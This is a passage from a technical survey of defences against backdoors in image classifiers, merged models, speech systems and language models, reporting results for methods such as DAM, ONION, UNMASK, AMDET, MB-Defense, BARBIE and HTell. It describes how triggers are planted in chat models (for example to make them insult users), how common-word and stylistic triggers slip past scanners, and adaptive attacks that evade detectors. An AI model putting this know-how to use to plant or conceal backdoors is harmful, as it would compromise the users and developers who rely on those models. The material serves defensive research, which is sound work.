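DAM left an ASR of about 36%, which is six times what random guessing would give and 11 points above the average of 25% for the separate clean models. The clean models are also a sensible baseline because their ASR presumably reflects how often the patches mislead a model that has no backdoor.

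The defence also worked much better against one backdoor than the other, which the average doesn't show. It reduced the ASR almost to the clean model's level on RESISC45 but had little effect on EuroSAT, where the trigger still worked on 86% of images.

DAM helped more when four of the six models were backdoored. Its average ASR was 36.1%, compared with 44.8% for Concrete AdaMerging, and on the four attacked tasks it was 34.0%, compared with 44.5%. Accuracy was again 0.7 points lower. Ordinary AdaMerging, which adjusts the coefficients but has no mask, had an average ASR of 40.7% in the same test, so DAM's advantage over it was smaller, at 4.6 points.

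Removing one part of DAM at a time showed that the safety loss by itself barely lowers the ASR. With two backdoored models, the ASR was 37.1% with neither loss applied to a mask and 37.0% with only the safety loss, which also reduced accuracy by about 5 points. The ASR fell noticeably only when both losses were used.

DAM was also compared with three defences that repair a model after merging: ANP, AWM and SAU. Although these defences used labelled images, they left the average ASR at 37.1% to 37.3% in the main experiment. Merging and repairing together took 44 to 49 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for DAM.

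Adding a second, clean model for each attacked task lowered the ASR more than using DAM alone. With two such models added to the original six, the ASR was 24.5% with DAM, about the same as for the separate clean models, and 29.5% with plain averaging. But a user who does not know which tasks are under attack would need a second model for every task, and could not be sure that the extra models were clean.

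DAM is a form of mitigation, like MM-BM's activation caps. Because it applies one mask to all the contributing models, it does not show which of them was poisoned, or whether any was. The user therefore cannot drop the poisoned model and merge the rest, or warn others who have downloaded it.

### Triggers that the original model already responds to

DAM resets suspicious weights to their original values, so it cannot remove a weakness that was already in the original model. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) argues that such weaknesses are the main danger in merging. An attacker who fine-tunes a public model can inspect its weights and look for patterns that already mislead it. The paper calls these patterns inherent triggers, and they exploit what is in effect an intrinsic backdoor in the original model. Injected triggers, by contrast, are patterns that only the poisoned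 contributor's model has learned.

In their six-task merges, an injected BadNets trigger had an ASR of 2.0% when the poisoned model was for CIFAR-100 and 0.7% when it was for ImageNet-100. The *BadMerging* attack, which uses an inherent trigger, reached 99.9% in both cases. Inherent triggers also worked when every contributor was clean, so checking each contributor for poisoning would not have prevented the attack. Zhang, Chi and colleagues had found a weaker version of the clean-contributor effect. Their trigger still had an ASR of 11% to 52% after merging when no backdoor had been planted.

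Injected triggers do not always fade, though. When Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoors into one contribution, even the simple BadNets trigger reached a 100% attack success rate in the six-task merge.

They study these attacks with backdoor vectors, which isolate the effect of poisoning from the effect of learning the task:

BV = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Both models in this formula are fine-tuned for the same task. Adding the vector to a clean model plants the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor. A defender does not have the attacker's vector, but different backdoors have similar vectors. The cosine similarity between the vectors of BadNets and *BadMerging* averaged 0.50 to 0.67, depending on the dataset, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

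The defender can therefore plant her own backdoor, with a plain white square as the trigger, and subtract its vector from the merged model. In merges of ten models for the same task, this cut the *BadMerging* attack's ASR from 27% to 11% on CIFAR-100 and from 84% to 51% on ImageNet-100, and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. Against an attack that combined four backdoor vectors, the ASR on ImageNet-100 fell only from 99.9% to 99.1%. Pawlak and colleagues present the defence as a simple baseline.

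### An extra model trained to resist triggers

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, take the opposite approach and add a task vector instead of subtracting one. They train an extra model to resist triggers and mix it with the merged model:

θ_new = θ_pre + (1 − α)·τ_merged + α·τ_anti

Their method, linear feature path minimization (LFPM), also needs a substitute for the unknown trigger. It first divides the merged model's internal features into a part that helps classify ordinary images and a part that does not. It then learns a visual pattern that strongly changes the second part while leaving the first almost intact. The search also favours patterns that change the features similarly for every image, since backdoor features tend to cluster together. Like DAM, LFPM therefore relies on a signature in the features.

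The extra model then learns to classify images correctly with and without this pattern. The training images have labels, so the loss penalizes confident wrong answers, which DAM's entropy loss does not. LFPM also trains for good results at many values of α. This takes little compute because mixing the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original gives roughly the same features as mixing the models' features directly.

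In the main test, the poisoned model was trained on CIFAR-100, and the target class belonged to a car-recognition task. LFPM reduced the ASR on the car task from 98.4% to 0.5%, while subtracting a backdoor vector left it at 64.2%. Even the separate car model, which the attacker had not touched, classified 79% of triggered images as the target class, which again suggests a weakness in the original model.

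LFPM reduced clean accuracy more than DAM did, from 63.6% to 58.7% on average and from 62.2% to 45.7% on EuroSAT. It also needed 10,000 labelled images from ImageNet, a large general photo collection. LFPM still reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to 2.4% against an adaptive attacker who made triggered images resemble the target class's ordinary features.

These figures do not show how much better LFPM is than DAM, because Zhu and colleagues did not include DAM in their comparison, and their 0.5% is for one attacked task, while DAM's 36% is an average over attacked and clean tasks. Still, the ASR on EuroSAT was 86% after DAM, far above LFPM's 0.5% on its attacked task.

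Merged diffusion models, which generate images, and merged language models have similar problems. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) proposes a defence for diffusion models that, like DAM, assumes a trusted original model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors that stay dormant in a contributor's language model until someone merges it. Some repairs after merging worked, but several left the ASR above 80% when the models were merged with a method called TIES. The paper recommends checking models before and after merging.

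### Poisoned samples in shared speech features

Developers of speech language models combine other people's models by connecting a speech encoder to a language model through a small network called a connector, rather than by adding weights together. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in such a system, using the click of a typewriter as the trigger. They attacked four tasks separately: transcription and recognising the speaker's emotion, age and gender. With their main encoder, the attack success rate was between 94% and 99%.

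Fortier and colleagues then reused one part of a poisoned system at a time and trained the rest on clean data. A poisoned encoder passed on the emotion backdoor with an ASR of 63.5%, but the transcription backdoor's ASR fell to 0%, and the age and gender backdoors also failed. With a poisoned connector or language model, the emotion backdoor's ASR was 19% and 17% respectively, about the rate expected from guessing among six emotions. They suggest that the emotion backdoor survived because a recording can plausibly express more than one emotion, so the clean training data contradicted the backdoor less strongly.

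They also tested whether poisoned recordings could be separated from clean ones by their internal features, as some detectors for classifiers assume. They sorted all the training samples labelled as the target class into two clusters, one of which should have contained the poisoned samples. This failed for all four tasks. The samples mostly separated by the speaker's gender, because the encoder's features serve several tasks at once and gender was more prominent in them than the backdoor.

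With four clusters, the poisoned samples ended up in the same cluster in every task. But Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, and a defender would not know how many clusters to use or which one contained the poisoned samples.

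## Finding trigger words in language models

The simplest defences for language models look for the trigger's lexical signature in the user's input. Attackers often choose a rare word, a meaningless string such as "cf" or an odd character, presumably so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. A second language model can measure how badly such a trigger fits into the sentence around it.

### Perplexity and word-by-word deletion

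A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. Perplexity (PPL) measures how poorly a text fits those predictions:

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to p_n are the probabilities of the text's n words. If each word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20.

If a language model gave the words in "The film was good" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.05, their product would be 0.000025 and the sentence's perplexity would be about 14. Suppose an attacker then inserted "cf" before "good". If "cf" had a probability of 0.00001 and the probability of "good" fell to 0.01 because it followed nonsense, the perplexity would rise to about 115.

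A basic filter rejects any text whose perplexity is too high. ONION, which Fanchao Qi and colleagues published in 2021, looks for the word responsible. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls:

score of word w = PPL(whole text) − PPL(text without w)

The table continues the invented example.

| Word deleted | Remaining text | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | film was cf good | 562 | −447 |
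| film | The was cf good | 669 | −554 |
| was | The film cf good | 266 | −151 |
| cf | The film was good | 14 | 101 |
| good | The film was cf | 119 | −4 |

ONION scores each word by how much more natural the sentence becomes without it. In a sentence with the trigger word "cf" inserted, "cf" may be the only word whose deletion makes the sentence more natural. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the suspect model. It calculates the scores using probabilities from GPT-2, a small older language model, so the defender does not need the suspect model's weights.

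*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested ONION on chat models with "cf" as the trigger. In Llama2-7B, ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 84% to 29% when the backdoor made the model insult the user, and from 88% to 45% when it made the model refuse to answer. In Qwen3-8B, the ASR fell from 49% to 34% for insults but rose from 42% to 61% for refusals. Perhaps ONION also deleted useful words and left instructions that the model could not follow.

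ONION did worse at flagging prompts that contain a trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) set its threshold to flag 5% of clean prompts. At that threshold, it flagged between 12% and 51% of prompts containing the trigger "sudo", a computer command, depending on the task. For a set of rarer triggers, such as "widdershins", it flagged 56% to 59%. A filter on the perplexity of the whole prompt flagged 10% to 28% of the "sudo" prompts.

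Yet in all but one of the tasks, the trigger had the highest ONION score in its own prompt at least 80% of the time. The trigger is usually the oddest word in its prompt, but clean prompts contain names, numbers and technical terms that are just as odd, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those prompts misses many triggers.

### Why ordinary words leave no lexical trace

Suppose the trigger is "very" and the sentence is "The film was very good". With invented probabilities of 0.05 for "very" and 0.1 for the "good" that follows it, the perplexity is about 13. Deleting "very" raises it to 14, so ONION gives the trigger a score of −1. The text is ordinary, and the link between "very" and the harmful behaviour exists only in the model's weights, which are not available to GPT-2. The defender also cannot ban "very", because many honest users write it.

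In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that generate both text and images. Some of their triggers were common words such as "cool", "proud" and "freedom". Another replaced the Latin letter "o" with the Greek omicron, which looks identical. In image-generation tests, the common words had an average attack success rate of 53%, compared with 58% for the look-alike letter, so using an ordinary word made the attack only slightly less effective.

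They then ran four existing prompt scanners on 100 clean prompts and 100 triggered prompts for each type of trigger. Two scanners, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and the injection detector in the toolkit LLM Guard, look for attempts to override a model's instructions. These two flagged almost nothing, because a request for a picture of a cool bus shelter doesn't override any instructions. The third looks for invisible characters and found nothing, because an omicron is a visible letter.

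The fourth scanner, which looks for gibberish, was the only useful one. It flagged no clean prompts and 70% of the prompts with look-alike letters, but only 4% to 6% of the prompts with common-word triggers.

None of the four defences is a perplexity filter, so the test does not directly measure how well ONION would have performed. ONION would probably detect many of the look-alike letters, because they turn familiar words into strings that GPT-2 has rarely seen. A rule against mixing Greek and Latin letters within a word would be simpler, but it would not detect "cool".

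### Fixed sentences, syntax and style

A whole sentence can also serve as a trigger without raising the perplexity. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, compared a fixed sentence, "Now answer the question.", with paraphrases that differed for every prompt. Prompts with either kind of trigger had about the same perplexity as clean ones. The researchers could detect the fixed sentence by counting word sequences across the training data, because the same few words kept recurring, but they could not detect the paraphrases this way.

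Counting word sequences requires access to the training data, so it helps a developer who is about to train on data from untrusted sources but not a user who downloads a finished model. The user could look for repeated phrases in the model's incoming queries, but an attacker may need to send the trigger only once.

With a syntactic trigger, the attacker rephrases the instruction to follow a particular grammatical pattern. Deleting one word leaves most of the pattern in place, so ONION has no single trigger word to remove. In Kim and Lee's four tests of such triggers, the ASR was 87% to 96% without a defence and 83% to 89% with ONION. ONION also hardly helped when the trigger was a fixed sentence.

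Triggers based on style or meaning are even harder to identify, because many different sentences can express the same thing. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that 40% to 60% of new paraphrases from the same source also activated their backdoor. They then trained the model to ignore up to 1,000 of the triggers, assuming the defender had discovered them. This removed much less of the backdoor than the same training did when the trigger was a fixed sentence.

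Such triggers can still leave a trace in the model's internal features. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues tested a feature-based detector on models that classify film reviews. With the language model BERT, it missed 32% of inputs in a Biblical style and 44% of those with a syntactic trigger, but none with rare words or a fixed sentence. With a version of Llama, it missed 32% of the inputs with rare words and none of the Biblical ones. How easy a trigger is to see in the text therefore doesn't reliably predict how easy it is to detect inside the model.

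### Measuring what each word does to the answer

Perplexity doesn't measure what matters most, whether the odd word changes the model's behaviour. Wang, Lin and colleagues published their own defence, UNMASK, in November 2026. It measures both this effect and how well the word fits its context. UNMASK works on masked diffusion language models, which start an answer as a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. Masked diffusion models can also fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt, which UNMASK requires.

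The program blanks out one token of the prompt at a time and makes two measurements. Influence is the change in the model's first predictions for the answer, averaged over the five positions that change most. Independence is

m / (m + c)

where c is the probability that the model gives the missing token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. An ordinary word is usually easier to guess from its context, so c is much larger than m and independence is close to 0. For a trigger, the context gives no help, and independence is above one half.

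The token's suspicion score is its influence times its independence. In the prompt "sudo Write a Python function that sorts a list", again with invented numbers, "sudo" has a c of 0.0001 and an m of 0.001. Its independence is therefore 0.91, and an influence of 4.5 gives it a score of 4.1. "Python" also affects the answer, with an influence of 1.5, but the context makes it easy to guess. Its c is 0.2 and its m is 0.001, so its score is only about 0.007.

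Both measurements are necessary. On one task, influence alone separated triggered prompts from clean ones no better than chance. Independence alone detected 66% of the rare-word triggers in one model, and the two together detected 99%.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 models backdoored with two kinds of attack. It caught 99.3% of triggered prompts on average while flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of seven older methods, which they adapted to diffusion models, caught 54.8%. UNMASK also identified the right token in 94% to 100% of cases. The check took less than a second per prompt, at most a fifth of the time needed to generate the answer when the model handled one prompt at a time.

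Once UNMASK has found the trigger, the defender can repair the model by inserting it into 512 clean prompts and training the model to answer as it did without the trigger. This lowered the average ASR from 95% to 1%. The average quality of clean answers, which another language model rated from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56.

UNMASK also caught every prompt in tests with three ordinary triggers, "please", "given" and "function". "Given" appears in 23% of the clean coding instructions and "function" in 15%. However, the attack put the trigger at the front of the prompt, where "function" looks out of place. The common words used by Braun and colleagues blend into the sentence, which should lower their independence. UNMASK has not been tested on such triggers.

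Trigger phrases are a weakness of UNMASK because it blanks out only one token at a time. The rest of the phrase may still activate the backdoor and may also make the missing token easier to guess. Detection was perfect in most tests with two- and three-word triggers, but it fell to 61% for one three-word phrase. A syntactic or stylistic trigger would be harder still to detect because it doesn't depend on any single token, but Wang, Lin and colleagues did not test one.

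One test used an adaptive attacker who trains the model to keep its first predictions the same with and without the trigger. This largely removed the backdoor, cutting the attack success rate from 82% to 6%. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one task in one model.

The paper's mathematics also implies that UNMASK can miss some triggers, because it measures a trigger's influence on each answer position separately, before the model has filled in any of them. For example, a two-word answer might normally be "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and a trigger might change it to "yes no" or "no yes", also with equal probability. Each position is still "yes" half the time, so the trigger's influence is zero until the model has chosen the first word.

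### Searching for a trigger that need not be a word

UNMASK can locate a trigger only after someone has used it. To check a model beforehand, the defender needs trigger inversion, which is hard to apply to text for the same reasons as MM-BD. Words cannot change in small steps, so a gradient search may end at an embedding that matches no real word, and there are too many possible texts to try them all. The defender also does not know the trigger's length.

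The defender can avoid these obstacles by searching for an embedding that doesn't have to match a real word. She inserts a made-up embedding into the text and adjusts its numbers as freely as Neural Cleanse adjusts pixels. If one activates the backdoor, she has evidence of an attack even though she doesn't know the trigger's wording.

AMDET, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Assimilation Matters*, works this way. It checks the text encoders of CLIP and similar models, which turn a caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Image generators and search tools use these encoders. A backdoored encoder might turn every caption containing the trigger into the numbers for "cat".

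AMDET relies on a signature called feature assimilation. An encoder updates each token by mixing in information from other tokens. In a clean encoder, most of this information comes from a marker at the start of the text, but in a backdoored one it comes from the trigger. The trigger's content therefore spreads to every token in the caption, and the tokens become similar. The average cosine similarity between the tokens of a triggered caption was typically around 0.8, clearly higher than in clean captions.

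The defender inserts an adjustable embedding v into thousands of ordinary captions and minimises

−S(v) + λ·D(v) + γ·A(v)

S is the similarity among the tokens of each caption. D is the similarity between the encoder's outputs with and without v, so a low D means that v changes the caption's meaning. A compares the outputs of the suspect encoder and a reference encoder when both receive v. The reference is an official or earlier version of the model that the defender assumes is clean, so a real backdoor should affect only the suspect encoder.

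### Natural triggers and the results for AMDET

The search also succeeds on clean encoders. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found an embedding for OpenAI's official CLIP that made an image generator produce nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the caption. Because of such intrinsic backdoors, a detector that relied on this search alone would raise many false alarms.

AMDET tells the two apart by making small changes to the recovered embedding and watching the loss. Around a planted backdoor, the loss forms a smooth bowl, presumably because training has shaped that region on purpose. Around a natural one, the surface is irregular. AMDET reports a backdoor only if three conditions hold:

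- the average token similarity exceeds 0.8 in at least 99% of test captions
- the output with v has a negative cosine similarity to the original output in at least 95% of them
- at least 80% of the curvature measurements around v are positive, as they would be in a bowl

In tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders, with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, AMDET caught an average of 88.9% of the backdoors, and 91.9% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 89.9%. A scan took 336 seconds on one graphics card. With CLIP, the detection rate stayed above 90% for triggers of every length tested, so one made-up embedding can stand in for a whole phrase.

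AMDET's errors differed between models, which the averages don't show. It raised no false alarms on the encoder SigLIP but missed about a fifth of its backdoors. On CLIP and LongCLIP it missed fewer, but about 12% of its alarms were false. If each comparison had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean ones there. In the paper's separate tests of AMDET's settings, 24% of the alarms were false even with the recommended thresholds.

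In the adaptive test, the attacker knew about feature assimilation and penalised it while planting the backdoor. AMDET still caught 97.1% of these backdoors at the strongest penalty, compared with 97.5% with no penalty, and the attack success rate (ASR) remained at 97.5%. But the attacker did not try to defeat the curvature check, and a backdoor with an irregular loss surface might be mistaken for a natural one.

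AMDET depends heavily on its reference encoder, and it caught no backdoors when tested without the comparison to that encoder. A suitable reference is easier to obtain than it was for Isolate Trigger, because it doesn't have to perform the suspect model's task. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned CLIP can usually get the original from its developer, although a backdoor already in the original would be a problem.

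Trigger words are harder to find in a chatbot. Wang, Zhang and colleagues considered only fixed triggers that push every caption towards one target, which gives the search a clear sign of success. A backdoored chatbot may instead write insecure code or flatter a politician, using different words each time. AMDET's results on encoders are therefore weak evidence of how well such a search would work on chatbots.

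### Planting a second trigger to remove the first

MB-Defense, Kim and Lee's own method, removes backdoors without searching for their triggers. It is for a developer who has to train a chat model on data that an attacker may have poisoned. The developer plants harmless backdoors, hoping the model will store them together with the attacker's, and then removes them all at once.

The first stage adds four meaningless triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each to 1% of the training examples. The model learns to answer each one with its own string of random words. In the second stage, the developer takes 128 clean examples that she has checked by hand and trains the model to minimise

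CE(x, y) − λ · log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean instruction x and its proper answer y. In the second, x_d is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, y_d is the random-word answer, and π is the model's probability of giving each answer. Training makes the proper answer more likely than the random one when the trigger is present.

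Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a set of 52,000 instructions, far more than most attackers could manage. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in Llama2-7B for a backdoor that makes the model insult the user. For the last trigger, GPT-4o rewrote the instruction in its own style.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Training on clean examples | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 83.5% | 29.4% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
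| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 80.6% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Syntactic pattern | 96.3% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o's style | 83.5% | 53.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

After MB-Defense, the attack success rate was at most 3.7% for both models and both kinds of behaviour. The defence worked against syntax and style triggers even though its own triggers were only pairs of letters. Performance on clean instructions dropped most clearly in Qwen3-8B, which followed 90% of them correctly after training on unpoisoned data, but 77% to 89% after poisoning and MB-Defense.

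Some evidence suggests that the backdoors merge. After the first stage, the defensive triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the random words. Kim and Lee also measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal features and found that the shifts partly overlapped. On average, 25% to 37% of one trigger's shift lay in the main directions of the other's, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

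The method is also surprisingly sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. These are the ASRs in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Defensive triggers | "cf" | Fixed sentence | Syntactic pattern | GPT-4o's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 97.2% | 81.7% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that with six triggers the model learned a general rule to respond specially to anything odd in the input, which strengthened the attacker's backdoor too. Clean accuracy also fell by roughly ten points, which might warn a developer of a problem. But she could not measure the ASR directly without knowing the attacker's trigger, and the best number of triggers may differ for another model. A model with several attackers' triggers could have the same problem, but Kim and Lee did not test one.

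## Detectors that examine internal features and weights

A trigger can be a patch, a faint pattern or an ordinary word, but it only works if it changes the model's answer. In an image classifier, it does this by shifting the internal features that the last layers turn into a class. A detector that examines those features and layers might therefore work without assumptions about what the trigger looks like. MM-BD comes close, but it still has to search over whole images. Several newer methods start from the network's internal features or weights instead, and some read the weights without running the model.

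### BARBIE: mixing the features of two classes

Older feature-based detectors measure how far the features of triggered images lie from those of clean ones. An attacker who controls training can defeat them by making the two sets of features similar. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly one class's features dominate another's when the two are mixed.

BARBIE cuts the network roughly in half. The first half turns an image into a list of features v, and the second half, f_c, turns v into a class. The relative competition score (RCS) is the smallest share of class k's features that changes the answer from class b to class k:

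RCS(b→k) = smallest β for which f_c((1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k) = k

Suppose the features of a stop sign give "stop" a lead of 6 over "speed limit", and those of a speed-limit sign give "speed limit" a lead of 4. If the second half of the network were linear, the lead of "stop" in a mixture with a fraction β of the speed-limit features would be 6(1 − β) − 4β, or 6 − 10β, so the answer would change to "speed limit" at β = 0.6. If a backdoor raised the stop sign's lead from 6 to 16, the answer would not change until β = 0.8.

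In a first experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Bai and colleagues used real triggered images. With an ordinary patch, the target class's average score was 0.65, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 in a clean model. Other backdoors made the score abnormally low. With an input-specific trigger, the target class scored 0.17, probably because features that suit one image have little effect when mixed with those of another. With a patch that has a single source class, the source class, rather than the target class, had the low score, 0.32, because the trigger easily overrides its features. BARBIE therefore tests for scores either above or below the normal range.

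The defender has no triggered images, so BARBIE creates the features by optimisation. For each class k, it finds one set of ordinary features and one set of isolated features:

ordinary: minimise L(f_c(v), k)

isolated: minimise L(f_c(v), k) − α · average of L(f_c(v), k′) over the other classes k′

L is the cross-entropy loss. The isolated features also lower the other classes' scores, much as MM-BD's margin does, which should make whatever the backdoor added stand out. This step matters on CIFAR-10, where raising α from 0 to 0.5 increased the average detection rate from 41% to 97%.

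BARBIE then mixes the isolated features of each class with the ordinary features of every other class, which gives 90 scores for a model with ten classes. It adds averages for each class and summary statistics, such as the spread and skewness of all the scores, bringing the number of indicators above a hundred. The defender records the lowest and highest value of each indicator across a set of clean models, widens that range somewhat, and reports a backdoor if the suspect model falls outside it.

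### BARBIE's results and its need for clean models

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested more than 10,000 models with 14 kinds of attack. The table shows the share of backdoors that each method detected in CIFAR-10 models. FreeEagle is an earlier detector that also optimises features inside the network. "Adaptive blend" is an attack designed to make triggered and clean images hard to separate by their features.

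| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | FreeEagle | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch, one source class | 17% | 8% | 66% | 93% |
| Blended pattern, one source class | 10% | 6% | 71% | 84% |
| Input-specific | 0% | 7% | 33% | 100% |
| Adaptive blend | 16% | 87% | 39% | 100% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 6% | 98% | 94% | 97% |

BARBIE flagged 3.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 models, and the other detectors flagged between 1% and 8%. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, BARBIE detected at least 90% of the backdoors from nearly every attack, with false positive rates just over 5%. It did worst on DRUPE, the attack on pretrained image encoders that MM-BD almost always missed. BARBIE detected 74% or 86% of the DRUPE backdoors, depending on the task the encoder was used for.

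The researchers also tried two adaptive attacks. One trained the model to give triggered images nearly the same features as clean images of the target class, and the other scattered the triggered images' features so that the search could not reproduce them. BARBIE detected at least 99.7% of the backdoors in every test. But neither attack was designed to return the competition scores to normal, and MM-BD failed when an attacker targeted the statistic it uses.

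BARBIE needs no images, but it needs clean models with the same task and architecture as the model being inspected, and its main tests used 60 per dataset. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suggest that the operator of a model-sharing platform could obtain such models, but an ordinary user normally has none.

The researchers tried using clean models for a similar task instead, such as models that classify pictures of clothing for CIFAR-10 models. The average detection rate was 79%, with a false positive rate of 5.7%, but BARBIE caught only 43% of the colour-filter backdoors with a single source class. The researchers also chose new settings for each pair of tasks by experiment, which a defender without suitable models could not do. Contaminated reference sets were less of a problem. With backdoors in 10% of the reference models, and a standard test to remove outliers, BARBIE detected at least 81%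 of the backdoors from every attack.

BARBIE did much worse in a later test by another group, detecting 88% of 1,350 backdoored models but also flagging 59% of 232 clean ones. The group, whose own detector is described below, suggests that its clean models were more varied because it trained them from different random starting points.

The number of reference models may matter just as much. The group had 150 clean models for calibrating older detectors, spread over 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, or seven or eight for each. If a range runs from the lowest to the highest value in n clean models, a new clean model from the same source falls outside it with probability

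2 / (n + 1)

That is 25% for seven models and about 3% for 60, and BARBIE applies more than a hundred such ranges at once. Widening the ranges reduces false alarms. Without widening, BARBIE flagged 16% to 22% of clean models even with 60 reference models. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that false alarms fell sharply as they added reference models.

### Head Random Probing

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that works without optimisation. It feeds random numbers into the prediction head, the last layers of the network, and measures how strongly each class responds.

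In a head with a single layer, the logit of class i is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where h is the list of features, w_i holds the weights of class i, and b_i is a constant called the bias. If a trigger shifts the features from h to h + δ, the target class t has to beat every other class j by some margin Δ:

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

As in the linear argument for MM-BD, the trigger has to outweigh the first term, the ordinary content of the image. Training can do this by enlarging the target's weights, adjusting a few of them to match δ, or raising the target's bias. Yu, Yin and colleagues argue that any of these changes tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class. Random points should therefore land there more often.

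Small changes in the weights can have a large effect on the output. Suppose the head receives 512 features, each a random number between 0 and 1, and the target class's weights are on average 0.01 higher than those of the other classes. This raises the target's logit by about 512 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.56 relative to the others. In a ten-class model whose logits are otherwise equal, the target's probability rises from 10% to about 59%.

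Before probing, HTell runs 32 images of random noise through the rest of the network to find the approximate range of the features. If the features are never negative, it normally probes with random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they can have either sign, it draws the numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. The bell curve caught more backdoors on EfficientNet (97% against 63%), but the even spread caught more on ResNet-18 (99% against 81%).

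For most architectures, HTell scores a class by its average probability over all N probes. For PreActResNet-18, it uses

√(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

which gives more weight to a few strong responses. Over ten probes, a class with a probability of 0.1 every time scores 0.32, while a class with a probability of 1 once and 0 otherwise scores 1, although both average 0.1. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, HTell reports a backdoor and names that class as the target.

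On the main test set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoors and flagged 2.1% of the clean models. It took about 13 milliseconds per model. The table compares HTell with older methods on a smaller set. DQ checks the final layer's weights for an outlier, and FeatureRE is the version of trigger inversion that also uses internal features.

| Method | Backdoors detected | Clean models flagged | Average time |
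|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 0.012 s |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 6,108 s |
| DQ | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.0002 s |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.2% | 15.1% | over 24 h on TinyImageNet |
| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.6% | 12,058 s |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 412 s |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 538 s |

BARBIE is scored more leniently than the other detectors because it does not have to name the target class. MM-BD's low score does not independently confirm its low score in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, because the same group ran both tests and evidently reused some models.

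HTell also caught 60 of 60 DRUPE backdoors. Clean-label and all-to-all backdoors may not make any single class stand out, so for these Yu, Yin and colleagues compared the whole pattern of class responses with the average pattern in clean models. This version detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors, which defeat the outlier tests in Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean models. But it cannot identify the target classes.

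Like BARBIE, HTell uses no images but needs examples of other models. The researchers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of random numbers, the score and the threshold for each architecture. They acknowledge that a new architecture would be a problem. A platform with many models of the same design could avoid setting a threshold by ranking them by score and inspecting the highest first. In collections with 10 backdoored and 100 clean CIFAR-10 models, such rankings had an average precision of 91% to 100%.

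### Backdoors outside the prediction head

HTell's greatest weakness is that a backdoor can be outside the head. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained 560 models with two adaptive attacks. One kept the target class's weights and bias close to those of the other classes, which reduced HTell's detection rate to 54% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on GTSRB. The other kept the head of a clean model and planted the backdoor in earlier layers, which reduced the detection rate to 11% and 5%. With this second attack, the models lost less than a percentage point of clean accuracy and the ASR rose slightly.

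The second attack gives the model the same head as a clean model, so the head's response to random features contains no evidence of the backdoor. Other detectors that examine only the final layer fail for the same reason. Moving the probes back to the last block of feature layers raised HTell's detection rate to 92% and 89%. But an attacker who expected this could try to leave that block unchanged too, and the researchers did not report how many clean models the modified test would flag.

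### Starting from images unlike the training data

A third detector, TRODO, begins with images that do not belong to any of the model's classes. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, create these by heavily distorting ordinary pictures. TRODO then makes a small change to each picture, chosen to raise the model's highest class probability as far as possible, and averages the increase:

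S = average of [confidence after the change − confidence before]

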